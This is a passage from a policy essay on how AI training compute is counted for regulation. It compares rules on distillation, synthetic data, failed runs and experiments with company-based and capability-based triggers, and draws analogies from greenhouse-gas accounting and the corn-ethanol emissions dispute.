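The third adjustment is for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. The studies they cite report compute savings of 20% to 76%. Adjusting for a saving of about half would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. They also offer 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 as more cautious options, because a developer who saves 76% needs only 24% of the usual compute.

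Counting the whole project misses most of the compute that model expansion saves. In an experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute. Training the small starting model took only 1% of the total, so including it adds little to the count. The developer never had to perform most of the saved operations. Regulators could lower the threshold to allow for such savings, but almost any improvement in training methods saves compute, so they would need to keep a list of techniques and update how much each one lowers the threshold.

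### One project under every rule

A hypothetical project shows how much these choices matter. A developer trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and releases only the student.

The teacher labels 2 trillion of the student's tokens with its estimated probabilities for each possible next token, which give the student more information than the correct answer alone. Producing these labels requires only a forward pass through the teacher, which takes two operations per parameter for each token.

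| Item | Calculation or assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^25 |
| Training the student | 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (10^13) | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Teacher labels | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 2 × 10^24 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 trillion tokens generated by the teacher | 1 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | Assumed | 1 × 10^24 |
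| Abandoned student run | Stopped halfway through | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Experiments | Assumed | 4 × 10^25 |

The totals below apply to the student, since it is the only model the developer releases.

| Rule | What it counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Student training and reinforcement learning | 3.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Erben and colleagues | The same, plus teacher labels | 5.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
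| European Commission | The same, plus private synthetic data | 6.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Commission's list with the teacher added | The same, plus teacher training | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Whole project | Everything, before any exemptions | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The whole-project total is more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's. All three final-model counts are well below the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the student would not be presumed to pose systemic risk under any of them. Adding the teacher's training takes the total past that threshold, but only the whole-project count exceeds California's. The student's pre-training, which is all that a simple 6ND estimate of the model's training compute would include, makes up 38% of the Commission's total and about 2% of the whole project.

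The Frontier Model Forum's brief doesn't mention teacher labels or synthetic data, so the figure depends on how a developer interprets the brief. The most natural reading leaves both out and gives 3.4 × 10^24. A developer who included them would get 6.4 × 10^24, the same as under the Commission's list. California's wording also seems to give 3.4 × 10^24, because it mentions the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but none of the other items in the example.

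Erben and colleagues count distillation with teacher labels, but this doesn't fit well with their own test, which is based on the current state of the model in training. Labels for a fixed set of texts depend only on the teacher, so the developer could save them and reuse them for another student. Applied strictly, the test would exclude them and reduce the total to 3.4 × 10^24. Their cut-off rule could also lower the total. Reinforcement learning makes up 18.5% of the 5.4 × 10^24, so the developer could leave it out and report 4.4 × 10^24 unless the regulator asked for it.

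The European Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about whether the student is a separate model. They mention distillation as one of the methods that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Because they also define a single model broadly, a regulator might treat the student as a later stage of the teacher, which exceeds 10^25 on its own. But the Commission also excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation, even when the parent and the model under assessment are the same.

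The proposals from Pistillo and Villalobos would bring the student under the EU's stricter duties without changing its count. Their first rule for reused models would cover the student because the teacher exceeds 10^25. Their second would also cover it, because even the lowest total in the table is above the reduced EU threshold of 10^24. Neither rule would cover the student where the ordinary threshold is 10^26, because the teacher is below that figure and all three final-model counts are below the reduced threshold of 10^25.

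The whole-project total is only 7.6% above 10^26, so the exemptions proposed by Casper and colleagues could bring it below that figure. If the developer did a fifth of its experiments only to reduce risk, it could exclude 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would fall to 9.96 × 10^25. If the teacher were another company's open model, its training would be exempt too, leaving 4.8 × 10^25 even with all the experiments included. The six-month exception would prevent the developer from getting the same reduction by publishing its own teacher just before training the student.

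Dividing the experiments' compute among several models would also lower the student's total. If the experiments contributed equally to the student and three other products, the developer might assign the student a quarter of their compute, or 10^25 FLOP. The student's total would then be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, even though the developer had used the same amount of compute.

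## The case for regulating developers or capabilities instead

A law that applied to developers rather than models would not need to divide experiments among products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose such a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published their paper shortly after Ball joined the White House science office.

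Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is an illustration, and they suggest that lawmakers could count spending on compute alone. Spending on teacher models, failed runs and experiments would count.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold forces lawmakers to answer. One is whether to count compute twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. A harder one arises when a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status, and whether it matters that human researchers helped. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers,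 but they worry that states will choose different ones and that companies will design around them, so regulators will have to audit training methods without making anyone safer.

A company-based law also has less need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a duty to report on each new one leads to arguments about which changes create a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require companies to report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything they train, store or run. Companies might also have to report, between those regular reports, any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

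Some risks don't come from any one model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, or run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

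A spending test has accounting problems too. A developer that buys $3 billion of chips spends all of that in the first year, but if it writes the chips off over five years, its accounts show a cost of $600 million a year. If it uses the chips for both research and serving customers, it also has to divide that cost between the two uses. These problems are more familiar than those of counting FLOP, and they would affect few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US firms making frontier systems at five to ten.

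Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind are more cautious. In their 2025 article, they suggest regulating organisations as one of several options, because it would avoid the need to define each kind of compute precisely. They still consider compute useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny.

### Revenue and spending tests in state laws

California, New York and Illinois already use a company's revenue to decide whether it is a "large" developer with heavier duties, but only if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. California's $500 million limit includes the revenue of affiliates (DLA Piper, 2025). Illinois does the same and also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

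Ball and Ramakrishnan regard combined tests as a sensible intermediate step but think they keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish said, a test based only on spending could still cover the company's work on them.

New York's original 2025 bill came closer to their proposal. Its $100 million floor applied to a developer's total spending on compute for training frontier models, as well as to each model, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The revenue test has since replaced that floor.

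Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of how much AI development a company does. A new laboratory might spend $2 billion of investors' money on research before it sells anything. It would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test but would not be "large" in any of the three states. A twenty-person laboratory owned by a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would be "large" once it trained a frontier model.

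### Testing what a model can do

The other alternative is to apply the law to models that show dangerous capabilities in tests, however much compute they took. Much of the argument for this comes from criticism of the first compute thresholds. In an influential July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

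The criticism was largely a prediction, but some evidence for it appeared within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the compute threshold.

The Commission's power under the AI Act to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is partly a capability trigger. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider criteria including test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but also its size, training compute and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model could therefore qualify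 partly because of its popularity, which a pure capability test would ignore. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any such designation by early December 2026. Its new enforcement powers let it run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). But according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers only when those are not enough. Such discussions may leave little public record.

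Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose making capability the main trigger. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous behaviour such as deception, and about which results should cause alarm. A developer would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought new legal duties. Martino Lena describes a related problem in current EU practice, where developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these choices as decisions.

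A capability test also comes late because it needs a model to test, whereas compute is roughly known before training starts. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could use compute to predict what kind of advance a new model would bring and prepare for the risks, but also sees growing evidence that the basis for this method is weakening. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. A law could then require a developer to secure its computers against theft before the model exists. A spending test could apply just as early if it covered planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording does.

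### Three ways to draw a line around a company

Making the company the regulated unit replaces the question of what belongs to a model with the question of what belongs to a company. Besides equity share and operational control, the GHG Protocol offers a third answer, financial control, and defines each more exactly:

- **Equity share:** a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation, which is normally the percentage it owns.
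- **Financial control:** it counts all the emissions if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies in order to benefit from them. In practice, this usually means that it includes the whole operation in its financial accounts. Partners with joint financial control each count their ownership share.
- **Operational control:** it counts all the emissions if it has full authority to introduce and carry out its own operating policies there.

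Suppose the dairy with a 40% stake in a cheese factory now runs the factory, while a partner owns the other 60% and has financial control. The factory emits 10,000 tonnes a year.

| Method | Dairy's direct emissions (tonnes) | Partner's direct emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Financial control | 0 | 10,000 |
| Operational control | 10,000 | 0 |

The two figures add up to 10,000 only if both firms use the same method. If the dairy uses operational control and the partner uses financial control, they report 20,000 between them. If they swap methods, neither counts any of the factory's direct emissions. The GHG Protocol allows this double counting in voluntary reports if companies disclose their method, but not in emissions trading or certain mandatory programmes. Governments usually choose operational control, because the operator is normally responsible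 for complying with the law.

Under either control method, a company can also count fewer emissions from a business in which it owns a larger share. In the GHG Protocol's example, a fictional chemicals group owns 43% of one company and counts all of its emissions, because it runs the company and treats it as a subsidiary. The group counts no emissions from another company, despite owning 56% of it, because it controls neither the operations nor the finances. Real companies in the same industry have chosen different accounting methods. The standard describes BP as using equity share and Royal Dutch/Shell as using operational control.

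These rules are still changing. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) includes a draft plan to drop equity share, which only 2% of companies reporting to the disclosure organisation CDP used in 2023. The draft recommends financial control but still allows operational control, which the US Environmental Protection Agency describes as the most common choice. The final standard is due at the end of 2028, according to Terrascope, a carbon accounting firm.

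### Joint projects, subsidiaries and rented chips

The same three methods would give different answers for a joint AI project. Suppose Firm A owns 40% of a joint venture and runs its training, while Firm B owns 60% and has financial control. The venture spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and neither firm does any other AI development. Under equity share, A counts $600 million and B counts $900 million, so neither reaches Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The other two methods assign the full $1.5 billion to one firm, so only B reaches the threshold under financial control and only A reaches it under operational control.

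A law could avoid this by treating the venture as the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes joint ventures in its definition of a "person", along with groups acting together. But a venture that sells nothing is "large" only if its affiliates' revenue counts, and the Act defines affiliates by control. If two rich companies had equal shares and equal votes, they could argue that neither controlled the venture. The state might reply that they were acting together, but it would have to win that argument before the heavier duties applied.

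Subsidiaries are easier to handle if the law assigns spending by control rather than equity share. A parent that owns 80% of a laboratory spending $1.1 billion would count $880 million under equity share, but the full amount under either control method if it controls the laboratory. A company could still split $1.8 billion of research between two subsidiaries to keep each below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not mention affiliates, but they point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. A law that explicitly adds affiliates' spending together, as the states' laws do with revenue, would be safer than relying on courts to do it later.

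A company that rents cloud capacity decides what to run on chips that another company owns. New York's law applies to the company using the chips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers. A spending test would also include the developer's rental payments.

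Emissions accountants have found leased equipment much harder to account for. According to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), a working group discussed whether a company should count emissions from leased assets when the lease appears on its balance sheet or when the company has the right to use the asset. In July 2026, 13 of 42 members preferred the balance-sheet rule and 9 the right-of-use rule. Another 12 wanted the answer to depend on the company's method of control, and 8 abstained.

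Members objected that the balance-sheet rule would let a company reduce its reported direct emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it. Short-term leases often stay off the balance sheet, so a similar rule for compute could leave out chips that a developer rents for a three-month training run. A rule based on use would count those chips, so it is the better choice for AI.

### What a company test can miss

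Even a well-drawn company boundary can leave out a small firm with a strong model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this objection "perhaps more concerning" than evasion. If dangerous capabilities became cheap, a firm spending $50 million might release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. They argue the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest risks would appear there first. For other developers, they admit they have no very good answer, but they suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and, if the number of such firms is manageable, a separate company-based regime.

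The combined tests in state law cover part of this gap. In New York, a developer with little revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents if its model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. A small firm whose model stays below that figure has neither duty. The EU could use its designation power to cover such a model, but only after someone had noticed what the model could do.

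### Evidence that would favour each unit

The objection that a company test misses small firms would be weak if almost none of the strongest models came from developers spending less than $1 billion. Researchers could check this each year by ranking models by independent test results. Records of stolen training methods, failed internal controls or accidents involving many small models would strengthen the case for regulating the company. From 2028, New York must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents, but it will anonymise and combine them, which may hide the size of the developers involved.

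The case for capability triggers would be stronger if different evaluators got the same results from the same model, and if tests early in training predicted what the finished model could do. It would also need evidence that developers keep looking for dangerous capabilities when finding them has legal consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern would gain support if the Commission designated a model below 10^25 FLOP and other developers then published fewer test results.

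A compute count for each model would still be useful if it predicted the model's capability, before training, better than the company's budget did. It would be most useful for large companies that release both weak and strong models, because a rule based only on company size treats those models the same.

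## What the number is for: measuring a harm or flagging a model

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a dairy's boilers or a power station, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere. Accountants can therefore add tonnes from different sources to measure their combined contribution to harm. Lawmakers count FLOP, which do no damage themselves, because the total helps to predict what a model can do.

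In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reason that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these relationships is exact. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute only as an inexpensive initial filter to pick out models for closer study, such as capability tests. Harm would be a better measure of risk, but regulators can't measure it until it has happened.

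Environmental regulators use filters like this too. Heim and Koessler point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts a fuller study only if it does. In that respect, a compute threshold is more like a contamination check than like an emissions inventory.

### Completeness, double counting and precision

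An emissions inventory that leaves out a boiler is wrong, because the boiler's carbon dioxide is still in the air. Leaving something out of a compute count matters only if it makes the count a worse predictor. If every developer's experiments used half as much compute as its final run, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the final run alone would flag the same models as a threshold of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for both together. The omission matters when the ratio varies between developers, for example because one trains a large teacher model and another doesn't.

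This explains how Heim and Koessler could recommend counting only pre-training, while accepting that later improvements might help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They would allow for those improvements by setting the threshold lower. They argued that the research linking compute to performance covers pre-training, that developers fine-tune too often to keep recalculating the total, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. The last reason is weaker now that DeepSeek has used roughly 20% of R1's compute on post-training. Heim also co-wrote the later Joint Research Centre study, which counts post-training.

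As with scope 3 emissions, double counting is harmless as long as nobody adds the totals together. A total with no double counting can still mislead. Erben and colleagues note that merging two independently trained models adds their compute together without raising capabilities in proportion.

The two uses also require different precision. A power company that buys a permit for every tonne overpays by 40% if its estimate is 40% too high. The same error in a compute count has no effect unless the model is near the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two standard methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a difference of that size would not change whether a run of 10^27 is flagged, but it could put a run of 8 × 10^25 on either side.

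### Attributional and consequential assessment

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) has two main forms. Attributional LCA estimates what share of existing emissions belongs to a product, while consequential LCA estimates how total emissions change because of that product.

Suppose a cheese factory sells its whey, the liquid left over from cheese-making, to pig farmers, until a drinks company outbids them and buys all of it for protein shakes. If the factory and its farms emit 1,000 tonnes a year and whey brings in 5% of their income, an attributional LCA that splits emissions by price assigns 50 tonnes to the whey. A consequential LCA counts nothing for the cows, because they emit the same methane as before, but it does count the barley that the pig farmers now need instead. If growing that barley emits 80 tonnes, the result is 80 tonnes.

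A compute threshold is meant to flag models that may be highly capable, and neither a consequential nor an attributional count is quite designed for that. If a company uses a teacher model it would have trained anyway to train five students, a consequential count adds none of the teacher's training compute to each student's total. An attributional count might add a fifth of it, though each student is equally capable whichever count is used.

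### How a boundary decided the corn ethanol case

US law made the choice of boundary decisive for corn ethanol, which companies blend into gasoline. A 2007 act required the country to use 9 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2008, rising to 36 billion in 2022. Fuel from new plants qualifies only if its life-cycle emissions are at least 20% below those of gasoline. Plants begun before 19 December 2007 are exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Calculation of Lifecycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions for the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*. Congress also added a consequential element to the test by requiring EPA to include "significant indirect emissions", such as those from changes in land use.

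These emissions arise through prices. When ethanol producers buy corn that would have fed animals, corn becomes more expensive, and farmers elsewhere, perhaps in another country, clear forest or plough up grassland to grow more. This releases carbon stored in plants and soil.

In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) estimated the effect with a model of world agriculture. They calculated that corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years, instead of cutting them by 20%, and would increase greenhouse gases for 167 years.

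In its 2009 draft rule, EPA found that several biofuels missed their targets. In the final rule of February 2010, every fuel it assessed met its target, including corn ethanol from efficient new plants. EPA (2010) gives three main reasons for the lower emissions estimate for corn ethanol. The revised model assumed that farmers would get higher yields when prices rose and that a by-product of ethanol would replace more animal feed. New satellite data also suggested that displaced pasture would spread partly onto existing grassland, which releases less carbon than clearing forest. Biofuel supporters had criticised the draft, while some opponents thought the final rule favoured biofuels too much.

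Corn ethanol narrowly met the requirement to emit at least 20% less than gasoline. EPA projected that in 2022 it would cause 73.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that combines different gases) per megajoule of energy, against 93.1 for gasoline, a saving of 21.4%. The limit was 74.5 grams, so ethanol passed by 1.3 grams. Land-use change abroad added 30.1 grams to its total, and land-use change in the United States subtracted 3.8. Without either, the total would have been 46.9 grams, about 50% below gasoline.

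Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, replaced the domestic part of that forecast with an estimate based on what happened from 2008 to 2016. They compared actual land use with a scenario in which ethanol production met only the 2005 requirement. They estimated that the 2007 expansion raised corn prices by about 30% and added 2.1 million hectares of cropland. The carbon lost from this land, spread over 30 years, came to 29.7 grams per megajoule, and nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser added another 9 grams per megajoule.

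Replacing EPA's −3.8 with this 38.7 raises the total to 115.7 grams. Lark and colleagues made the same substitution in California's estimate and in GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory.

| Original estimate | Grams per megajoule | Compared with gasoline | With Lark and colleagues' US land-use figure | Compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, projection for 2022 | 73.2 | −21.4% | 115.7 | +24.3% |
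| California, 2019 | 71.0 | −23.7% | 104.7 | +12.5% |
| GREET, 2020 | 53.6 | −42.4% | 90.3 | −3.0% |

All three original estimates meet the 20% requirement, but none of the revised ones do. Lark and colleagues caution that replacing one item only partly revises an estimate, and that a proper comparison needs a full reanalysis with consistent boundaries.

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, object that the 9 grams of nitrous oxide are counted twice, because standard estimates already include emissions from fertiliser. In their *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022), Lark and colleagues explain that EPA used average fertiliser rates for its farming figure and counted the effect of land-use change separately, and that they replaced only the land-use figure. This seems to answer the objection for EPA's estimate but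 not for GREET, which uses actual fertiliser data up to 2018 and so may already reflect the expansion.

The critics have a better case on soil. Taheripour and colleagues think much of the new cropland was idle farmland that returns to use whenever prices rise, and that the estimated soil losses could be two to eight times too high. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checked the estimate in *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Lark and colleagues attribute 320 million tonnes of emissions to 4.4 million acres, or 72.7 tonnes per acre. Most of that land came from a federal programme that pays farmers to stop growing crops for 10 to 15 years. To store 72.7 tonnes in 15 years, an acre would have to gain 4.85 tonnes a year, but USDA's model uses about 0.4.

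Lark and colleagues had already replied to Taheripour's group that some land stays in the programme for more than one contract, and that their soil data include grassland with a history of farming. Longer enrolment doesn't close the gap, since even 30 years would require 2.42 tonnes a year.

But even if the critics are right about soil, corn ethanol could still fail EPA's test. Dividing the 29.7 grams by eight and dropping the nitrous oxide leaves 3.7 grams for US land use, where EPA had subtracted 3.8. This raises EPA's total to 80.7 grams, only 13% below gasoline. The same correction to GREET's total, which starts much lower, leaves ethanol about 41% below gasoline, enough to pass easily.

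The two groups also disagree about how much of the extra ethanol the law caused. Taheripour and colleagues point to other causes, including oil prices and a ban on a competing fuel additive. Lark and colleagues reply that their baseline accounts for the ban, and that their results apply to extra demand for corn ethanol whatever its cause. This reply supports their estimate of ethanol's effects better than their estimate of the law's effects. Any consequential assessment needs a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

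More soil samples could still settle part of the ethanol dispute, because the amount of carbon that left the ground is a physical fact. Measuring chips could not settle whether a failed run belongs in a model's compute count, because that depends on whether including the run improves the prediction.

### Weighting gases and operations

To add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions, accountants have to give methane a weight. Methane traps much more heat but breaks down much sooner, so its weight depends on the period they choose. A tonne of methane from cattle causes about 27 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and about 80 times as much over 20. A farm that emits 10 tonnes of methane and 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide would report the equivalent of 370 tonnes of carbon dioxide using the 100-year weight, or 900 using the 20-year weight. The choice of period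 is partly a value judgement, but once accountants have made it, they can use the same weight for every farm.

Compute thresholds weight all counted operations equally, although some kinds of training seem to add much more capability per FLOP. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra reinforcement learning to make it reason through problems. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

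That comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting o1 work for longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is firmer evidence, because its scores come from the same model at different points in training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

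Both examples involve models from 2024 and early 2025. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that capability per FLOP has kept rising, but it doesn't separate pre-training from post-training.

Giving reasoning training more weight could change a model's legal status. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 10^25 on reasoning training has an unweighted total of 9 × 10^25. If each operation in reasoning training counted three times, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

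A fixed weight, whether three or any other number, would be hard to justify. The gain from reasoning training depends on the quality of the original model and on the task, and a large improvement in mathematics may be weak evidence of improvement in biology. The gain probably also shrinks as developers do more of this training. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so a weight based on early models could soon be too high.

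Heim and Koessler discuss a broader form of weighting called effective compute, which measures how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP but would have needed four times as much with the methods of a few years earlier, its effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers don't agree on which performance measure to use or when to apply it. Effective compute also can't be measured until the model is trained, and by then a regulator could use the test results directly, which removes much of the reason for converting them back into compute.

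Numerical precision raises the same issue. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count operations of every precision equally. Equal counting would measure energy use poorly, because lower-precision operations need less electricity. It is easier to defend as a predictor of capability, since 16-bit and 32-bit operations are almost equally useful. But 8-bit operations may contribute less to training, and if so, a developer that switches to them will see its count rise faster than its model improves.

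If read literally, the EU's threshold for floating-point operations would not cover models trained with whole-number arithmetic, which developers might one day use. Heim and Koessler avoid this related gap by writing "operations" rather than "FLOP."

### Testing whether a wider count predicts better

The existing research doesn't show whether a wider boundary would predict capability better. Heim and Koessler point out that the research covers pre-training. That mostly reflects what researchers have measured, so it isn't evidence that a wider count would do worse. Erben and colleagues report that compute beyond pre-training has a more complicated relationship with capability. It correlates weakly with average scores across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them.

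Whether counting an item helps predict a model's performance may depend on the item. A teacher model's compute could help explain why a small student model performs so well. Counting failed runs could make the prediction worse, because they raise the total without improving the model.

Researchers could test this with itemised compute records for, say, 60 models released in the same year, so that progress in training methods didn't distort the comparison. Independent evaluators would give every model the same tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The researchers would then add one item at a time to the count and see whether the ranking by compute moved closer to the ranking by test results. If they also estimated weights, they would need to check them on models from developers left out of the estimation. Otherwise, a formula with more weights would fit better simply because it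 had more numbers to adjust.

They would also have to keep the number of flagged models constant. A wider count produces larger totals, so at a fixed threshold it flags all the same models and possibly more, and it would seem better at catching capable ones even if the extra items were meaningless. Erben and colleagues think thresholds should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The researchers could therefore set the threshold for each count to flag 15 of the 60 models and check how many of the 15 best performers it caught. If counting pre-training alone caught 9 and adding teachers raised that to 13, there would be a good case for including teachers. If adding failed runs then lowered it to 12, failed runs should be left out, however much compute they used.

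Outside researchers would struggle to run this test because most developers don't publish a breakdown of their compute. The European Commission could ask for one under its new powers, but it would get usable figures only from developers that had recorded each item separately.

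## Distillation and synthetic data: who carries the teacher's compute

Epoch AI lists three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher, and generating the teacher outputs that the student learns from. Every compute rule counts the student's training. The rules differ on whether to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and nearly all leave out the teacher's training, which is often the largest of the three.

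### How large each amount can be

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. If the teacher labels every token the student trains on, the labelling takes more compute than the student's training when the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Labelling as many tokens as the teacher itself trained on takes a third of the teacher's training compute.

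An early example is DistilBERT, a language model that the company Hugging Face released in 2019. It kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

Meta's Llama 4 models show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Meta distilled Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, from Behemoth, which has 288 billion. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 but postponed its release. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so its own training took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Behemoth trained on the 30 trillion tokens that Meta had assembled, it took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23 times as much. That would put Behemoth well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Maverick's own training is well below it.

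Labelling all of Maverick's training text in a separate pass through Behemoth would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU threshold on its own. According to its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta avoided most of that work by training the two models together and reusing calculations from Behemoth's training as labels for most of Maverick's text. Maverick's total stays at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP if those calculations count toward Behemoth, but could reach 1.5 × 10^25 if they count toward Maverick.

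Generating synthetic text usually takes less compute than labeling, because developers generate far fewer tokens than they label. For Microsoft's 2024 model phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. The data came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its training compute estimates, so outsiders who rely on those estimates miss that compute.

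A teacher model can also contribute without writing anything the student copies. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Other developers use models to judge and filter human-written text. A rule that counts "synthetic data generation" may not cover models used only for judging and filtering.

### From the EU's draft to its final guidelines

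*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) praises the European Commission's draft guidelines because they count teacher models used in distillation. The final guidelines exclude the training of those models, so it looks as if the Commission changed its mind between April and July 2025.

The draft doesn't quite support that account. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) never mentions teachers or distillation. It counts synthetic data generation and the training of earlier models whose parameters go into the new one, but neither passage covers a teacher whose parameters stay outside the student. The draft also excludes activities before the large pre-training run, which on a literal reading would exclude a teacher the developer had already finished. Casper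 and colleagues' statement is therefore an interpretation of the draft, which left the question open until the final text settled it.

The draft made no exception for public synthetic data, and it let developers use reasonable estimates when the data came from another company's model. The final version counts only synthetic data that is not public.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) may still cover some student models through section 2.2, which defines a single model broadly. If a student counts as only a later stage of its teacher, it shares the teacher's legal status and nobody needs to add up its compute.

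Whether that applies probably depends on how the developer made the student. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. A developer that shrinks its teacher by deleting parameters, then restores lost performance with a short round of distillation, has not done a second such run, so the result looks like a version of the teacher. Maverick had its own pre-training run on trillions of tokens, so it looks like a separate model. The draft stated that another large pre-training run by the same company creates a distinct model. The final text drops that sentence, so the Commission could decide otherwise.

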